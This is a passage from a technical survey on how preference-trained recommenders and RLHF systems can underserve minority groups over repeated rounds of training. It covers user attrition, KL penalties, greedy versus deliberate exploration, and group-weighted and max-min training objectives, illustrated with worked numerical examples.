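The evidence on how recommenders change over many rounds comes from simulations. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) ran three recommendation algorithms for 20 rounds on a million film ratings, about a quarter of them from women. After each round, simulated users picked films from their recommendations, and the simulation added these picks to their profiles. Women's recorded tastes drifted further from their starting point than men's, and moved towards those of the whole, mostly male, population. Some drift was inevitable because the simulated users picked films by their position in the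 list, regardless of their own taste. Real users might have ignored more of the recommendations.

Wang, Chen and colleagues simulated five users and five items, and compared random recommendations with a policy trained on the clicks the system had happened to record. The trained policy received more clicks overall, 2,916 against 2,484, but the two worst-served users' share fell from 36% to 14%, and their clicks dropped by more than half. A developer who watched only the total would have seen an improvement.

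### When badly served users leave

So far, the members of N have gone on using the system and supplying a fifth of the judgements. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study what happens if people leave when a system serves them badly. In their model, the expected size of each group changes from one round to the next according to

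users next round = users now · ν(loss) + new users,

where ν is the fraction of users who stay, and falls as the group's loss rises. The developer then retrains on data from whoever is there.

In the sleep-advice example, suppose that the policy always gives A and that people stay if they get the response they would have chosen. Each round, 20% of M and 90% of N leave. A group's size levels off when departures equal arrivals, which happens when its size is the number of new users per round divided by the fraction who leave, 1 − ν. M settles at 5 times its arrivals per round and N at 1.1 times. If N makes up 20% of new users, its share of all users falls to about 5%, and the pooled probability of choosing A rises from 66% to 76%.

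These leaving rates are unrealistically high for one piece of sleep advice, but only their ratio affects the final shares. If 2% of M and 9% of N left each round, N would still fall to 5%, but more slowly. Departures can even hide a change in who wants the product. If N made up three quarters of new users, it would still supply only 40% of the comparisons, and the pooled reward model would still favour A.

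Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a fair balance between equal groups can be unstable. In one of their examples, the system outputs a single number, half of the users want −1 and half want +1, and the loss is the squared distance from what they want. An output of 0 gives both groups the same loss. If the share of users who want +1 rises by chance to ½ + δ, the output with the lowest average loss moves to 2δ. The loss becomes roughly 1 − 4δ for those users and 1 + 4δ for the others. If a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays and equal numbers of new users join each group, the imbalance grows by a factor of about 3/e, or 1.10, every round, even though the groups started out equal.

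The paper's simulation shows the same process in a classifier. Two groups began with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 more each round, and one simple rule could have classified both accurately. Small random differences in accuracy accumulated, and after about 300 rounds one group's accuracy dropped quickly in most runs.

The researchers then collected data from 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants copied tweets with the help of an autocomplete system and said whether they would keep using it. The tweets were in either African American English or standard American English, and the systems had learned from different mixtures of the two. The researchers used the answers to estimate how retention depends on each group's share of the training data. They then simulated the rounds because a live experiment would have cost too much, so they did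 not observe anyone actually leaving. They also grouped people by the dialect of the tweets they were given, regardless of how they themselves wrote.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that seemingly fair rules, which treat groups equally by some common measure, can make representation more unequal over time if that measure is not what makes people leave.

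*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models several services that compete for the same users. In the model's stable outcomes, each subpopulation uses a single service, and users are better off than they would be if everyone shared one service. Members of N who find a service that specialises in long plans may be content, but the original service still learns nothing about them, and those who can't or won't switch are still badly served.

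Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, call this the "overspecialization trap". They prove that when people choose their habitual service at least half the time regardless of its quality, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the full population, even though a model that suits nearly everyone exists. They tested this on census records, film ratings and product reviews. In one census experiment, a service stuck in the trap predicted employment about 18 percentage points less accurately than a model trained on everyone. The data were real, but the researchers simulated people's preferences between services.

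None of these studies observed the loss of users in a deployed system trained on preferences, and there appears to be no published measurement of it. The conditions for it exist, however. Han and colleagues trained on "love" reactions, which only people who still use the product can send. Nie and colleagues report changes in engagement for Meta's character system as averages rather than by group.

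One of their two measures could improve when a badly served group gives up. "Engagement depth" averages only over people who engage at all during the test. If 80 users send 30 messages each and 20 users send 5, the average is 25, and if those 20 stop altogether, it rises to 30. The other measure, "engagement breadth", includes inactive users and would fall, unless the remaining users became active often enough to offset the loss.

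### How far a KL penalty and a fixed dataset help

A KL penalty keeps the rare response possible, but the minimum probability it guarantees can be tiny. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the best policy gives every response at least e^(−R/β) times its probability under the reference policy. With R = 1, this factor is about one third at β = 1 but one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. Accordingly, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) finds that a term in the guarantee for greedy learning grows exponentially with 1/β, so deliberate exploration has the better guarantee when the penalty is weak.

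This protection also requires a fixed reference policy. If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, a developer can choose a cautious β every time and still end up with a policy that hardly ever gives B. At β = 1, each round of training on the pooled reward multiplies the odds of A by 1.94, so after ten rounds they are 760 to 1, the same as after one round at β = 0.1.

Meta's system falls somewhere in between. According to Nie and colleagues, training starts from the published Llama 3.1 model, which limits the build-up. But earlier preferences can still carry over in two ways. The first stage teaches the model to imitate responses that the reward model scored highly for recent user messages, and the last stage uses a reference policy that is a moving average including later checkpoints.

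The candidate responses in an offline dataset may lack variety from the start, even without a sampling loop. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* drew sets of four responses to everyday requests from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, such as religious ones, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. Many of the paper's 15,000 survey participants preferred such responses. A grieving person who wants a chatbot to acknowledge their faith can't express that preference by choosing among four secular replies.

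In the study, common training methods could not learn these preferences from responses sampled in the usual way, even with the original PRISM responses. Generating responses with more randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

Developers may also remove informative pairs on purpose. Nie and colleagues filter out comparisons by differences in length and emoji count, to keep the reward model from simply learning to favour long or cheerful replies. This is a sensible precaution, but a strict version would discard every pair made up of one plain sentence and one long plan, which are exactly the pairs on which M and N disagree.

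### What experiments with language models have found

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models exaggerate a trait when they train repeatedly on their own outputs. The researchers gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, gushing tone. In the DPO experiments, each cycle treated the latest model's responses as preferred and the initial model's responses as rejected.

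The traits generally grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model and used it as the reference policy. They mostly did not grow stronger when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth there stopped after the second cycle. These results fit the expectation that changes can add up across cycles when the reference policy moves.

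This experiment is only indirect evidence about minorities, because no people made the choices and the "preferred" response was always the newer model's. As a trait grew, the models' outputs at first became less predictable, whereas the sleep-advice example would suggest a collapse in variety. Variety fell only in runs where the text became incoherent. A policy may therefore produce many different responses that all appeal to the same people.

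Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to recommend young-adult books from real readers' histories on Goodreads, and it mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. When the researchers altered the data so that many mainstream readers appeared to have read certain niche books and authors, recommendations for the readers who liked those books improved considerably, with little loss of overall accuracy. The experiment shows that a language model can recommend poorly for a minority and that more data about the minority's taste can help. Because each model was trained only once, the experiment doesn't show whether the model's own recommendations would have made the problem worse.

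## When differences among users replace deliberate exploration

A system that gives everyone the same kind of response learns little about other kinds, but one that adapts to its users collects more varied data without deliberate exploration. If it shows long plans to the people who seem to want them, for example, it also learns which long plans are good. Bandit researchers have shown that this variety can be enough for greedy learning to succeed, so nobody has to receive an apparently worse response for the benefit of later users. How much this helps a minority depends on what varies between users, how often members of the minority appear and how strong the KL penalty is.

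### Data from people with different options

The two-item recommender described earlier kept recommending item 1, with its estimate for item 2 stuck at 50%, because its visitors were interchangeable. Suppose instead that one visitor in ten can't use item 1, perhaps because it isn't available in their language. The recommender has to show these visitors item 2. After 1,000 visitors, it has about 100 more ratings of item 2, and its estimate has risen close to the true 70%. It then recommends item 2 to everybody, without any deliberate exploration.

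Users usually differ by degree. In a linear contextual bandit, each option has a list of features x, and its expected reward is a weighted sum θ · x, with weights θ that the learner doesn't know. The learner sees the options available to the current user, picks one and observes its reward. Even greedy choices produce data about every weight if the options differ from user to user in enough ways, but the data leave some combination of weights undetermined if all the chosen options look alike.

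*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) uses this model to study how a majority affects a minority. Each user comes from the majority with a fixed probability, and the learner knows the user's group. Unlike in the sleep-advice example, where M and N want different things, both groups have the same weights θ and differ only in the options available to them. One policy is therefore best for everybody, so any harm to the minority must come from how the system learns.

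Minority regret is the total reward that minority users lose by not getting their best available option. The group externality is an algorithm's minority regret when it runs on the minority alone, minus its minority regret when it runs on everybody. A negative externality means the minority would be better off without the majority.

### When a majority harms or helps a minority

In the paper's main example, a navigation service sends people over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either, so one user in 400 has a choice. The better bridge has an expected reward of 1/2 and the other has 1/2 − 1/√T, where T is the total number of journeys.

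The service uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty. Here, the bonus for a bridge is proportional to 1/√n after n journeys over it. When the service runs on everybody, the bottom bridge has far fewer journeys and so gets the larger bonus. LinUCB therefore picks the bottom bridge for the minority users who can take either one. When the service runs on the minority alone, the top bridge has fewer journeys, so LinUCB picks the top bridge for those users.

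With a million journeys, the smallest bonus the proof allows ends up at about 0.034 for the bottom bridge and 0.008 for the top. These bonuses determine the route because the true difference between the bridges is only 0.001.

| Better bridge | Minority regret, minority alone | Minority regret, everybody | Effect of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Stays bounded | Grows as √T | Harm |
| Bottom | Grows as √T | Stays bounded | Help |

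The harm in the first case is easy to avoid in hindsight. About 47,500 minority users have no choice but to cross the bottom bridge, so there is little need to send others over it.

No algorithm can match LinUCB's better result in both cases. Raghavan and colleagues prove that when each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, any algorithm's expected minority regret grows at least in proportion to √T. If the two success rates differ by ε, each journey provides information proportional to ε². With ε = 1/√T, the total information from T journeys stays below a constant, however large T is, so no algorithm can reliably tell which bridge is better.

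The minority loses at most 2.5 units of reward in total, because only about 2,500 of a million users have a choice and a wrong choice lowers each one's reward by 0.001. The example deliberately uses options with nearly equal rewards, and the result concerns how fast regret grows. Still, it shows that extra data from a majority can leave a minority worse off even when both groups want the same thing and the algorithm explores by a well-tested rule.

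### Greedy learning with small variations

The same paper's positive result requires more variety than two fixed bridges provide. Raghavan and colleagues add a little random noise, with standard deviation ρ, to every feature of every option. Their greedy learner always picks the option that looks best under its current estimate of θ, which it updates after each batch of data.

This works because the greedy learner can use its data to simulate observations it never made. Suppose an untried option lies halfway between two options the learner has tried, so x = ½x₁ + ½x₂. The average of the two observed rewards has the right mean for the untried option, and adding a little noise gives it the right variance. Because the features are noisy, a large enough batch covers every direction in feature space. From such a batch, the learner could simulate one round of any other algorithm, including one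 that explores. After any number of batches, it therefore has at least as much information as that algorithm would have after the same number of rounds.

For the minority, the guarantee is that

greedy minority regret ≤ Y · (best minority regret) + a term of order √d/ρ², up to logarithmic factors.

Here Y is the batch size, d is the number of features, and "best minority regret" is the smaller of the regrets that any chosen rival algorithm would have on the minority alone and on everybody. All regrets are averaged over a prior distribution for θ. The impossibility result for the bridges no longer applies, because a journey over the top bridge now also gives a little information about the bottom one.

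According to the paper, negative externalities "essentially vanish", which is true of growth rates but not necessarily of amounts. The batch size must be at least 1/ρ² times a power of the logarithms of d and T, so with ρ = 0.1 the bound allows the greedy learner to do at least a hundred times worse than its rival. The bound may be pessimistic, but it guarantees little when options barely vary.

Chatbot responses also need to vary in the features on which people disagree, and it is uncertain whether they do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that more random sampling mostly varies the wording.

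### Shared features and individual tastes

In preference learning, everyone can usually receive the same responses, and it is tastes that differ. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* adapts the argument to this case. The reward of response a to prompt x for user i is

R_i(x, a) = λ_i · φ(x, a).

The system has to learn both the features φ, which are the same for all users, and each user's head λ_i, the vector of weights that user i places on those features. In each round, a known user sends a prompt, the system samples responses from a policy fitted to its current estimate of that user's reward, and the user picks one. The system then refits the features and all the heads to the accumulated choices. It adds no bonus for uncertainty, so learning is greedy.

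The paper measures the variety of users with the matrix

G = E[λλᵀ],

which averages λ_iλ_iᵀ over users, weighted by how often each one turns up. To see what G does, suppose the system has the features of some response wrong by a vector g. User i's predicted reward is then off by λ_i · g, and the average of its square over users is gᵀGg. If this is zero, the error makes no difference to any user's predicted choices, and no amount of data from these users will reveal it.

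The diversity condition applies this to every alternative set of features that, combined with nearly the same heads, would lower the average reward of users' top-ranked responses by at least a fixed amount. For all of these alternatives, the average of gᵀGg over prompts and responses must stay above some positive number. A lemma gives a simpler test: the condition holds whenever G has full rank, which means that the users' heads together span every feature direction.

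The paper's main theorem is that, if the condition holds, the total regret of greedy learning stays below a fixed ceiling however long the system runs. This regret counts only the response the reward model ranks first for each user. The responses users see are drawn from a randomised policy and may be worse. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, for example, a system that knew N's preferences exactly would still show members of N response A 10% of the time, but its regret by this measure would be zero.

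If the condition fails, a second theorem gives a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This bound applies to every learner that keeps each response's probability within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference policy. It only doubles between a thousand and a million rounds.

This lower bound may not describe any real case. Both theorems assume that the set of possible reward models is compact and continuous, and that for each possible model every user's best response beats the others by at least a fixed margin. The paper's appendix proves from these assumptions alone that any model with positive regret fits the choices worse than the true model by at least a fixed amount. Another theorem in the appendix shows that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition, so the condition can't fail under the paper's assumptions.

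Intuitively, this is because the paper averages regret over the same users who supply the comparisons. An error that gives some of them a worse top response also changes their predicted choices, so it can be detected with enough data. If only members of M use the system, it may never learn what N cares about, but this affects none of its users. Full rank would matter if members of N joined later, because the system would not have learned the features they care about from the existing users' choices.

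The paper's simulation is broadly consistent with the upper bound. It has 10 users, 10 features, and 100 prompts and 100 possible responses for each user. The researcher ran it three times, for 400,000 rounds each, at β = 2, 1 and 0.5. At least 99% of the regret came in the first half of every run, although at β = 1 the system still ranked the wrong response highest in round 379,720.

Two design choices limit what the simulation can show about minorities. All 10 users appear equally often, so there is no minority. In each pair, only one response comes from the learned policy. The other is drawn at random from all 100 possible responses, which is a simple form of deliberate exploration that the theorem does not rely on. Removing a user would also have been informative, since nine heads can't span 10 features.

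### What imbalance does to the guarantee

A small case shows how group shares enter the theory. Suppose there are two features, how quick a response is to read and how thorough it is. Members of M care only about the first and members of N only about the second, so their heads are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If N's share is s, then

G = (1 − s) · (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + s · (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ,

which is a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues 1 − s and s. It has full rank for any s above zero, so the condition holds even if N makes up one user in a million. Unlike a pooled reward model, a greedy learner with user heads therefore eventually ranks the right response first for N too.

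The time this takes depends on s, N's share. If the system misjudges thoroughness by δ, the average squared error in predicted rewards is sδ², because the error affects only N's choices, so the evidence against it shrinks in proportion to s.

The regret bound depends on this evidence through γ, the smallest average amount by which a model with positive regret fits the choices worse than the true model does. The bound's leading term is proportional to 1/γ², apart from a logarithmic factor. If the hardest error to detect concerns N's feature, γ is roughly proportional to s, so the leading term grows roughly as 1/s². The table compares this with the number of comparisons needed to collect 500 from members of N.

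| N's share | Smaller eigenvalue of G | Comparisons needed for 500 from N | Leading term, relative to a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 2,500 | 6.25 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

The last column is derived from an upper bound, not from measured slowdowns. Nobody appears to have tested how such a learner's regret changes with group shares. The simple count suggests that if N's share fell from 50% to 5%, learning about N would take 10 times as long, rather than 100 times. The proof squares this factor because it allows for random noise in everybody's choices, including M's. In this example, M's choices have no bearing on thoroughness, so a sharper analysis might well remove the square.

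The average also doesn't show how much each individual loses. Suppose the system needs 500 comparisons from N and ranks the wrong response first for N until it has them. N's total loss is then about the same whether N makes up 50% or 5% of users. With 1,000 users, though, that loss is shared by 500 people at a 50% share and only 50 at a 5% share, so each person in the smaller group bears 10 times as much. If dissatisfied members of N leave, the problem gets worse. A fall in N's share from 20% to 5%, as in the earlier example of departures, would multiply the leading term by 16.

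These results also require the system to know who is making each choice. The theorem applies to a fixed set of users who keep returning, and does not establish how quickly the system can learn a new user's head. In practice, user-specific reward models have to handle newcomers and people who supply only a few comparisons.

The strength of the KL penalty affects the bound more than group size does. For pairwise comparisons, γ contains a factor of e^(−4B/β), where B is the largest possible reward in absolute value after centring, so the leading term contains a factor of e^(8B/β). With B = 1, halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies this second factor by about 3,000. The factor comes entirely from online sampling and is absent from the paper's offline guarantee, which assumes that all comparisons come from the reference policy.

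The sleep-advice example shows the problem with online sampling. Suppose the system knows each user's group, has learned both groups' preferences correctly, and starts from a reference policy that gives A and B equally often. For each user, it samples both responses in a pair from the policy for that user's group. The table shows how many of 10,000 pairs contain both A and B, next to the earlier figures for a pooled policy.

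| β | One pooled policy | A separate policy for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,488 (898 judged by N) | 2,920 (360 judged by N) |
| 0.1 | 26 (5 judged by N) | 0.015 |

Separate policies give people what they want much more often, but they make pairs containing both A and B rarer. At β = 0.1, the system almost always shows A to members of M and B to members of N. Both responses are common across all users, yet hardly anyone sees the two together. If the system mistakes a new member of N for a member of M, about one pair in 500,000 will give that person a chance to correct the mistake.

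Raghavan and colleagues' model avoids this difficulty because the learner observes a reward for every option it shows, so a member of N who receives B provides information about B directly. In RLHF, the same person has to compare B with something else, and showing different responses to different users doesn't guarantee that the responses within each pair differ. The system can make them differ by taking one response from elsewhere, such as the reference policy or what other users like, but that is deliberate exploration.

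### The dispute over deliberate exploration

Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary RLHF, with one reward for everybody, needs deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* supports the view that it does not. Its logarithmic regret bound holds under both a general preference model and the Bradley–Terry model. In its experiments, greedy sampling did about as well as earlier methods that choose a policy in more elaborate ways.

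*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) goes further than the logarithmic bound and proves that the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays bounded. The two results are compatible because they define regret differently. The logarithmic bound compares the whole learned policy with the best policy under the KL penalty, while Kang's regret depends only on whether the reward model ranks the best response first, as in Kang's paper on user heads.

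In the sleep-advice example with β = 1, the best pooled policy gives A 66% of the time. A learner that estimates the reward difference as 0.50 instead of 0.66 gives A 62% of the time. This learner has some regret by the stricter measure but none by Kang's, because it already ranks A first. Kang's measure suits a developer who will use the reward model to pick the best of several responses, but it is less suitable for judging what people see while the system is still collecting data.

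Kang's theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the set of models the learner can fit, that the best response is better than every other by a fixed margin, and that β and the reference policy stay the same throughout. Its constants also worsen exponentially as β falls, as they do in the paper on user heads.

The accompanying simulation tests greedy learning under favourable conditions. It uses six possible responses and sets β to 1, 1/2 or 1/3. Kang generated problems at random until one had a clearly best response to every prompt, which happened on the 47th attempt. Across 50 runs at each setting, regret fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. This shows that greedy learning can be fast, but not that it stays fast when the best response is rare or only slightly better than the next.

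The case for deliberate exploration starts from weaker penalties. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, point out that the best values of the penalty weight β reported for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were about 0.01 to 0.02. They criticize a family of earlier exploration methods for exploring the wrong comparisons, but don't directly criticize greedy learning.

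One of their examples has three responses, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A method called VPO favours responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed baseline. If the baseline is the best response, the rewards of the two poor responses look uncertain, so the policy favours them. VPO samples both responses in a pair from this policy, so people compare the two poor responses with each other. These comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty about either one relative to the best response, so the policy keeps favouring them.

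Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best one for about ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. With r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and more than 240 million at β = 0.05. Although this policy explores, it gets stuck in much the same way as the majority-trained policy that only compares two versions of A.

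Comparing each new response with one from the reference policy does not always solve the problem. If the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible response, both a good response and an excellent one will beat it almost every time, so people's choices will reveal little about which is better. Li and Yan prove that this failure can also last for a very long time, although the loss they guarantee is small, at least 0.01 per round with probability at least 1/64. XPO, which Xie and colleagues designed to overcome the failure of online DPO, uses a version of this comparison with the reference policy.

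Li and Yan's own algorithm replaces the fixed baseline with the most recent policy, so the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves. It compares a response from the previous policy with one from the new policy, which favours responses that are uncertain relative to the previous policy. Regret grows at most as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T for small β, and the bound does not depend exponentially on 1/β. However, the analysis covers only a single prompt. The bound also grows with at least the square of the number of possible responses, so it gives no useful numerical guarantee for free text, where that number is enormous.

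The disagreement is therefore mostly about which limit matters. Greedy learning has the better guarantee when β is fixed and the number of rounds is unlimited, because a logarithm eventually falls below any positive power of T. But when β is small and the number of rounds is realistic, the exponential constant can outweigh every other term in the bound, making the guarantee useless. The examples with rare responses show that greedy learning must sometimes perform badly, though a poor guarantee alone doesn't prove that it does so in practice.

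Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that greedy sampling also has slowly growing regret, of order (log T)², under a broad class of penalties other than KL. One of their bounds grows in proportion to 1/β, not exponentially. But these results depend on the assumption that the features of the available responses provide enough coverage. Greedy learning can cope with a weak penalty when coverage comes from the set of responses itself, but a weak penalty greatly increases regret when coverage has to come from a policy that has almost stopped giving certain responses.

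Members of N gain little from either side's guarantees as long as everyone shares one reward. A learner that has found the exact pooled reward has no regret under any of these definitions, even though it ranks A first for members of N. To give them B, the system would need to know or infer who is asking.

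## Correcting the imbalance through weights and training objectives

A developer who doesn't know which group a user belongs to when they type a prompt can still decide how much each group counts during training, but the result is one policy for everybody. In the sleep-advice example, this correction can only change how often everybody gets B, and giving B more often helps members of N but hurts members of M. The methods differ in how far they take this tradeoff, and in how well they work when a group has supplied little data or nobody recorded who belongs to it.

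### Reweighting the comparisons

The simplest correction multiplies the loss of each comparison by a weight. If each comparison from N counts four times as much as one from M, each group contributes half of the total loss. The pooled probability of choosing A is then 0.45, the same as if half of the comparisons came from N, and the learned reward difference is −0.20.

At β = 1, a policy trained on the new reward gives B 55% of the time, a fairly even compromise. At β = 0.1 it gives B 88% of the time, so the weights have mostly shifted the loss from N to M. Members of N now get the response they would have chosen 81% of the time instead of 10%, while members of M get theirs 27% of the time instead of 80%. The figure for all users falls from 66% to 38%.

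The change is also abrupt. A and B tie when a comparison from N counts three times as much as one from M. At 2.5 times, the policy at β = 0.1 still gives A 77% of the time, so a modest increase in the weight makes B more likely than A.

A less contentious use of weights is to correct for a group's underrepresentation among annotators. If N made up 20% of users but only 5% of annotators, the pooled probability would be 0.765, and weights that restored N's true share would bring it back to 0.66. Survey researchers routinely make this kind of correction. It doesn't help N in the sleep-advice example, because N's share of annotators there already matches its share of users.

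Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of this loss of precision. When the two groups have equal total weight, it is 4s(1 − s) times the number of comparisons.

| N's share | Weight of an N comparison relative to an M one | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 64% |
| 5% | 19 | 19% |
| 1% | 99 | 4% |

Weighting also makes errors in the group labels matter more. Suppose a developer files 5% of M's comparisons under N by mistake. Without weights, this changes nothing. With equal group weights, it undoes the correction. The comparisons filed under N favour A 22% of the time instead of 10%, the pooled probability rises to 0.508, and the policy at β = 0.1 gives A 58% of the time instead of 12%.

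Mistaken choices do less damage if they are spread evenly across the two groups. When annotators in both groups choose wrongly at the same rate, both groups' figures move towards one half, and B keeps its lead as long as fewer than half of the choices are wrong. But if the mistakes occur only in N's comparisons, perhaps because one careless contractor supplied them all, an error rate of one in eight is enough to erase the lead.

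### Weights that follow the loss

Inverse-size weights have no effect when the groups are equally large, even if the model fits one of them much worse. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, let the weights depend on the model's performance instead. Their abbreviation, GRPO, is the same as that of the batch-based method described earlier, but here "group" means a group of people. The objective is

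minimise over π the largest of the losses L_g(π),

where L_g is the DPO loss on group g's comparisons. Each training step draws one comparison. It then multiplies the weight of that person's group by the exponential of the loss, scaled up for small groups, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Finally, it updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. A group with high accumulated losses therefore gains influence until the model fits it better.

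In the sleep-advice example, if both groups share a single reward difference Δ, M's loss is 0.7Δ smaller than N's. The larger of the two losses is lowest at Δ = 0, which corresponds to a weight of 43% for N. But a reward difference of zero means that training leaves the reference policy unchanged. If that policy gives A half of the time, so does the trained one. If it gives A 99% of the time, members of N are as badly served as before, even though the two groups' losses are equal.

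Ramesh and colleagues avoid this conflict by adding the group's name to the prompt, so their model can answer M and N differently. This makes the method a borderline case, with one set of model weights but potentially a separate policy for each group. It also means that the algorithm would keep shifting weight to M even after the model has learned both groups' preferences perfectly. M's loss would still be 0.50 and N's only 0.33, because members of M agree less with one another.

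The first experiments used two artificial groups, 300 comparisons and 20 repetitions. The adaptive weights gave a lower worst-group loss than plain DPO or inverse-size weights. Their advantage over inverse-size weights was small when the groups differed only in size and much larger when their preferences also differed.

The second set of experiments fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each comparison treated a country's most popular answer as preferred over another answer drawn at random. Adaptive weights raised accuracy for the country the model fit worst and narrowed the gaps between the countries' losses. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two with the worst fit were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data. The base model did poorly on these two before any preference training. So the method also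 corrects gaps unrelated to group size. That may be a good thing, but it doesn't test for majority-group bias.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues, whose impossibility result rules out a single reward model that suits every group, proposed max-min training as a response. It fits a separate reward model to each group and then maximises

the lowest group reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

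At every step, the algorithm scores the current policy with each group's reward model, then makes a normal reinforcement learning update using the model that gave the lowest score.

The main experiments, from 2024, used the same language model and simulated annotators as the test with varied group ratios described earlier. Each of three datasets paired two sets of preferences, A and B. GPT-4 judged how often the trained policy beat the original model on 50 prompts. The table gives each group's win rate in per cent. Group B is the minority when the ratio is 10:1.

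| Training | Dataset 1, A / B | Dataset 2, A / B | Dataset 3, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 10:1 data | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| One reward, 1:1 data | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Max-min training raises group B's win rate by about 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 rows. The 1:1 rows are the fairer comparison, though, because the paper describes learning the groups' reward models from equal numbers of users. Compared with those rows, group B gains 8, 2 and 3 points, and a win rate over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. Both groups did slightly better under max-min in all three datasets, which is possible because real prompts have many responses and some please both groups.

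Learning separate rewards may explain part of such gains. In a controlled experiment, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) separated groups with different preferences during reward learning. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

Max-min training, which optimizes for the group with the lowest reward, doesn't always produce the highest minimum. *APPA* (2026) proposes adaptive group weights for federated training, where groups keep their own data, and compares them with max-min on survey questions from many countries. Max-min produced fairly even scores across groups, but both the lowest group score and the average were lower than with adaptive weights. This may be because max-min learns from only one group at each step.

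### Reward, regret and the choice of zero

Another example shows how much the objective matters. As in the earlier case of a minority with strong preferences, group M makes up 80% of users and values response A at 0.6, while group N makes up 20% and values response B at 3. Each group values the other response at zero. If the policy gives A with probability p, M's expected reward is 0.6p and N's is 3(1 − p).

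Max-min training equalises these two rewards, which happens at p = 5/6. Starting from an even split, M has the lower reward, 0.3 compared with 1.5 for N, so the algorithm moves the policy towards the majority's response. Max-min training favours the group with the lowest reward, which is not always the smaller group.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose minimising the largest regret of any group instead. A group's regret is how much less reward it gets from the shared policy than from the policy that suits it best. M's regret is 0.6(1 − p) and N's is 3p, so the largest regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/6. The table ignores the KL penalty.

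| Objective | Policy gives A | M's reward | N's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Never | 0 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1 time in 6 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| Max-min | 5 times in 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Pooled reward, sharply optimised | Always | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |

The pooled reward model scores A about 0.10 above B, so a policy trained on it gives A 74% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. Of the four objectives, this one produces the lowest average reward. The objective with the highest average is difficult to use. Shirali and colleagues showed that the average reward can't be determined from anonymous comparisons.

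Max-min and min-max regret give opposite answers here only because of where the zero of each group's reward scale is set. If each group's favourite response counted as zero and the other as a loss, of 0.6 for M and 3 for N, max-min would also give A one time in six. As noted earlier, the data can't determine the zero, so under max-min the developer's choice of zero decides which group mostly gets its favourite response in this example. Regret doesn't depend on that choice because it measures each group's reward relative to the best that group could achieve.

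Both rules still depend on how the groups' gains are scaled. If a developer rescales both groups' gains to 1, max-min and min-max regret both give an even split, and the highest average switches from B to A. The figures 0.6 and 3 come from how consistently each group chooses, so if members of N are just more decisive, the figures overstate how much the outcome matters to them. *MixDPO* (2026) models preference strength as varying across the data, but it still has to infer that strength from choices.

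In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) look for policies that improve on the starting point for every user, whatever the social welfare function. A shared policy cannot achieve this or any other Pareto improvement when A and B are the only responses.

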